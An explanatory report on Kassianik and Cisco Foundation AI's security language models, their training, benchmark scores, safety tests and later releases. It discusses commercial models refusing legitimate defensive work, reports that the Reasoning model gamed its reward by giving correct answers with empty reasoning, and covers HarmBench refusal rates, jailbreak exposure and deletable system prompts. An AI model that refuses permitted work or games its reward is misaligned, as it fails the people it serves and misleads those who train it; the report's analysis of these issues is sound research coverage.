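In his red-teaming papers, Kassianik looks for ways language models fail. In April 2025, he and colleagues at Foundation AI published a language model for people who defend computer systems. Cisco says Foundation AI's purpose is to make cybersecurity faster, smarter and more adaptive with AI. Kassianik continued testing models, and the first version of the capability-gap study came out a month later, but most of his documented work since April 2025 concerns the team's own models.

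Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) described the first of these models, Foundation-Sec-8B, in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*. Kassianik is the first of the paper's 18 authors and, with Dhruv Kedia, a contact for the paper and for organisations that want to use the model.

The team gave several reasons why security staff made little use of the best general models. Clean public security data is scarce. Models make things up and perform worse on data unlike their training data. The field is so broad, from phishing to cryptography, that most existing tools handle only one task. Commercial providers also put guardrails on their models that hinder security work.

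### Do guardrails hold defenders back?

Commercial models may refuse legitimate security work because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For example, a model may refuse to tell an analyst how a piece of malware steals passwords because a thief could use the answer. Kassianik and colleagues also wrote that serious attackers have the computing power and data to train their own models. If so, refusals do little to stop those attackers, while defenders who rely on commercial models lose a useful tool. The team did not measure how often commercial models refuse legitimate work, so the size of the problem is unclear.

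The argument about attackers applies only to well-funded ones. Guardrails can still stop people who could not train a model themselves, and they matter more as models improve. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest simulated network that AISI has built for testing hacking ability. In 2025 a refusal mostly withheld information, but today it may prevent a model from carrying out an attack.

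Foundation AI's test of security agents, Sec-ACE, suggests that guardrails hinder some defensive jobs much more than others. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) reports that ten of 28 models have no scores on offensive tasks, eight of them because their providers refused the tasks or do not serve them. Those ten models hold seven of the eight best scores for defence, so a model that refuses to attack can evidently be excellent at investigating an intrusion. But a penetration tester, who attacks a system with its owner's permission, cannot use such a model for the attack.

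One compromise is to give selected defenders access that the public does not get. Developers began to restrict their most advanced models in early 2026 because of security risks, according to Cisco's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Defense* (2026), but Cisco worked with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Selective access suits a company of Cisco's size better than a university or a small charity.

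Those smaller organisations can download an open-weight model, but so can attackers. Vijay and colleagues tried to limit this risk with Antares, Foundation AI's later family of models for finding flaws in code. They called the models dual-use, banned offensive use of the two smaller ones they released, and kept the largest and best one inside Cisco. Foundation-Sec-8B was a safer release because it can answer questions about security but cannot search a code repository or run commands.

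The complaint is therefore a good argument for giving more defenders access to strong models, but a much weaker one for having no safeguards. The team did not argue for the latter, and later recommended adding a filter to its own chat model.

### How the team made Foundation-Sec-8B

The team used continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on text from a single field, in this case security. The task is the same as in the original training, predicting the next token (word fragment). Earlier security models had trained on fewer than 2 billion tokens, whereas continued pretraining in other fields often uses tens or hundreds of billions.

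To find more text, Kassianik and colleagues started a web crawler from a list of security websites. It followed links only from pages that passed a relevance check. They also wrote separate programs for good sources that a general crawler handles badly. The crawl alone collected more than 4 TiB of raw data.

The usual quality filters throw out valuable security text, so the team did not filter an existing web collection. A record of a software flaw may consist mostly of version numbers, file names and abbreviations, so a program that checks for good English gives it a low score. The team tested several such filters on 1,000 random documents, found that they rejected pages from two standard security databases, and dropped most of the filters.

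Relevance was harder to judge. The first filter accepted any document that contained one of about 800 security terms, which let in too many irrelevant pages. The team then trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents, half of them relevant and half not. On documents it had not seen, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.924. F1, which the Merlion team also used, combines precision and recall:

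F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of accepted documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the classifier accepts. A precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.90, for instance, give an F1 of 0.924. A classifier that accepted everything in an evenly split collection would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, supplied the labels, so the F1 score measures agreement with Gemini, whose judgement may differ from a security expert's.

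After filtering, the team removed duplicate paragraphs and personal information, and gave extra weight to good material on attackers' methods. The remaining text came to 5.1 billion tokens, or just under 25 GiB, about 0.6% of the raw data. Yang and colleagues later put the training data at 8 billion tokens. The team held back 1% of the text for testing and used the rest to train Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

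### Matching a vulnerability to its root cause

The model's best result came from CTIBench, a set of tests on cyber threat intelligence. In one of its tasks, the model is given a description of a software flaw from CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and has to name the type of mistake behind it using CWE, a numbered list of weaknesses.

One description concerns Novel-Plus, a web application that lets an attacker insert database commands into certain page settings. The right answer is CWE-89, the number for SQL injection. This case is fairly easy because the description names the problem. Other cases, such as a stack overflow in a router, are less clear-cut. The overflow could fit both a broad category for writing outside the permitted memory and a narrower one for overflows on the stack, but the test accepts only one answer.

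Kassianik and colleagues ran each model ten times. The table gives the average share of correct answers, with the standard deviation between runs after the ±.

| Model | Root-cause matching | Threat intelligence questions | SecBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 0.720 ± 0.017 | 0.662 ± 0.007 | 0.723 ± 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (parent model) | 0.630 ± 0.024 | 0.623 ± 0.012 | 0.735 ± 0.011 |
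| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.709 ± 0.010 | 0.678 ± 0.008 | 0.832 ± 0.008 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.659 ± 0.002 | 0.670 ± 0.003 | 0.800 ± 0.002 |

Foundation-Sec-8B scored 9 points higher than its parent model, well outside the variation between its own runs. It led Llama 3.1-70B, a model almost nine times its size, by only 1.1 points, or about 11 of the task's 1,000 questions. That is less than the variation between runs, so the two models were about level. This is still a good result for Foundation-Sec-8B, which is much cheaper to run.

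The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is uneven because Foundation-Sec-8B received five solved examples before each question, while GPT-4o-mini received only the question. Foundation-Sec-8B needed the examples to identify the task because it had no chat training. The later chat version, which does not need examples, led GPT-4o-mini by a smaller margin of 3.7 points.

The extra training did not improve every score. On SecBench, a broader security quiz, the model scored slightly below its parent model, and on a third quiz, CyberMetric, the two scored the same. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, fell from 0.617 to 0.593. Some loss of general knowledge is common after this kind of training.

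Google reported that SecGemini, its security model from the same period, scored 0.861 on root-cause matching, 14 points higher than Foundation-Sec-8B. SecGemini is a reasoning model with access to live threat intelligence, advantages that Foundation-Sec-8B lacked. SecGemini was in closed preview, whereas anyone could download Cisco's model and run it on private data.

### The Instruct version

Foundation-Sec-8B continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In August 2025 the team released Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which people can use as a chatbot. Kassianik is second of 17 authors on the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025).

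The team first trained the model on examples of instructions and good answers, many of them machine-generated. It then trained the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. It left the teaching of security facts to the earlier stage because previous research suggested that teaching a model new facts at this stage makes it more likely to invent things.

The new model scored higher than Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1-8B on root-cause matching (0.692 against 0.558) and on following instructions (0.811 against 0.791). It scored lower on four of the six security tests, including SecBench (0.685 against 0.723), and on MMLU (0.602 against 0.679).

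Weerawardhena and colleagues also looked for test questions that had leaked into public training datasets. A model that has already seen the answers can score well without understanding the subject. They searched for matching text, then for passages with similar meaning, and had a language model check the matches. In the Primus-Reasoning dataset, they found between 75% and 92% of the root-cause questions, depending on the method. Its makers had openly built it from CTIBench, so the result also confirmed that the search worked.

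Elsewhere, the search by meaning raised many false alarms. It flagged 28% of the CyberMetric questions in the Tülu 3 dataset, but the language model confirmed only 0.6%. Security texts share so much vocabulary that such a search can match unrelated passages.

This check does not settle whether Foundation-Sec-8B was trained on the answers. Its training text came partly from public vulnerability databases, where a record may list the root cause next to the description. Yang and colleagues later ran a more informative test, using the same task with vulnerability records from 2024 and 2025, which they describe as unseen. The Instruct version beat Meta's chat model by 14 points on those records, compared with 17 on the original test in the same round of measurements, so most of the gain seems to be real skill.

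The team tested the model's safety on all 400 HarmBench requests. The model refused or answered safely in 92% of cases, leaving about 32 harmful answers. Adding the Llama Guard filter raised the rate to 99%. Yang and colleagues later measured 95% for the model alone and 62.75% for Meta's general-purpose chat model. The team had complained about guardrails, yet its model refused more often than Meta's. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so these results do not measure how often the model refuses legitimate security questions.

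The 92% also does not show how well the model would resist a persistent attacker. Weerawardhena and colleagues acknowledged that the model had not been trained specifically for safety or against jailbreaks, and they strongly recommended extra safeguards.

### The Reasoning version

The January 2026 report on Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning lists Kassianik sixth among 21 authors, so he contributed to this model too, though probably less than to the first two. The model shows its reasoning, so an analyst can check how it reached a conclusion.

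Yang and colleagues started again from the base model and trained it on about 2 million worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote five answers to each problem, a program marked each one right or wrong, and the training made the correct answers more likely. Because the program checked only the final answer, the model at first learned to give correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning, in some cases just the word "No". The team solved this by penalising reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive.

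The finished model scored 75.3% on root-cause matching, against 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On more recent records, its lead narrowed to 70.4% against 70.1%. GPT-5 did much better on general threat intelligence questions, scoring 81.9% against 69.1%. Reinforcement learning seems to have slightly lowered the model's score on Cisco's own test of multi-step reasoning, from 44.0% to 41.1%, while GPT-5 scored 64.3%. The model did impressively for its size on one narrow task, but it does not match GPT-5 in security generally.

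The model's safety depends heavily on its system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation, which anyone who downloads the model can delete. The model handled 54.25% of the HarmBench requests safely without a system prompt, 93% with one, and 98.25% with both a system prompt and Llama Guard.

### Alert summaries in Splunk

According to Cisco's *Foundation AI*, Cisco began using the Instruct version in its own products in December 2025, starting with Cisco Identity Intelligence. The Splunk announcement of February 2026 was about a version specially trained for security operations centres, where analysts sort through constant alerts.

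When an analyst asks for a summary, the model writes an overview of the incident, a timeline and suggested next steps. It also links the alert to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The feature previously used Llama 3.1-70B, which needs about 140 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB, so it should be faster and cheaper to run.

Cisco reported faster and more consistent summaries but gave no figures for speed, cost or accuracy. The benchmarks test whether a model can name the cause of a software flaw, so they don't show how well it summarises incidents. Cisco also kept the details of the training secret. It did not describe what Kassianik contributed. It thanked 13 other people alongside him and lists the same post on Amin Karbasi's author page.

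According to Cisco, SoftBank uses the general Instruct model to help sort alerts about suspicious software, and Deloitte Japan has begun to test it for its security operations.

### Antares and Sec-ACE

Neither Antares nor Sec-ACE, the team's two main releases in the second half of 2026, lists Kassianik as an author. Karbasi announced Antares on 21 July with ten named collaborators. According to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026), Cisco presented it as a cheaper way to search large codebases repeatedly without sending private code to an outside company.

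An Antares model can read the code but not change it. It looks for suspicious passages, reads the likely files and submits a list. On a 500-task benchmark from Cisco, the largest Antares model had an F1 score of 0.223, close to the 0.229 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vijay and colleagues estimated that the full test cost less than $1 with Antares and $141 with GPT-5.5.

On average, about 70% of the files Antares named were wrong, and it missed nearly four in five of the vulnerable files. It did much better on the smallest repositories, with an F1 of 0.828, but these made up only 20 of the 500 tasks. For a large codebase, it can suggest where to look first, but a person still has to check the results.

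Sec-ACE, which Zhuoran Yang and Karbasi announced on 2 December 2026, tests AI agents on whole security jobs instead of knowledge. Its 1,294 challenges are 850 hacking puzzles, 229 live systems to break into, 37 intrusions to investigate and 178 real flaws to repair, according to the Taiwanese news report *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (商傳媒, 2026). The agent gets a goal and an isolated workspace, chooses its own tools and works until it submits an answer, gives up or runs out of resources. Most tasks have an exact answer. For repairs, a language model judges whether the patch fixes the flaw, and Yang and Karbasi also report whether a known attack still works and whether the software passes its own tests.

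GPT-6 Cyber scored highest on the puzzles (78.9%) and the live systems (86.9%), Claude Opus 5.5 on investigations (76.6%), and Claude Fable 5.1 on repairs (74.7%). The cost per call on the puzzles ranged from $0.06 to $3.84, with no direct link to performance, 商傳媒 reported.
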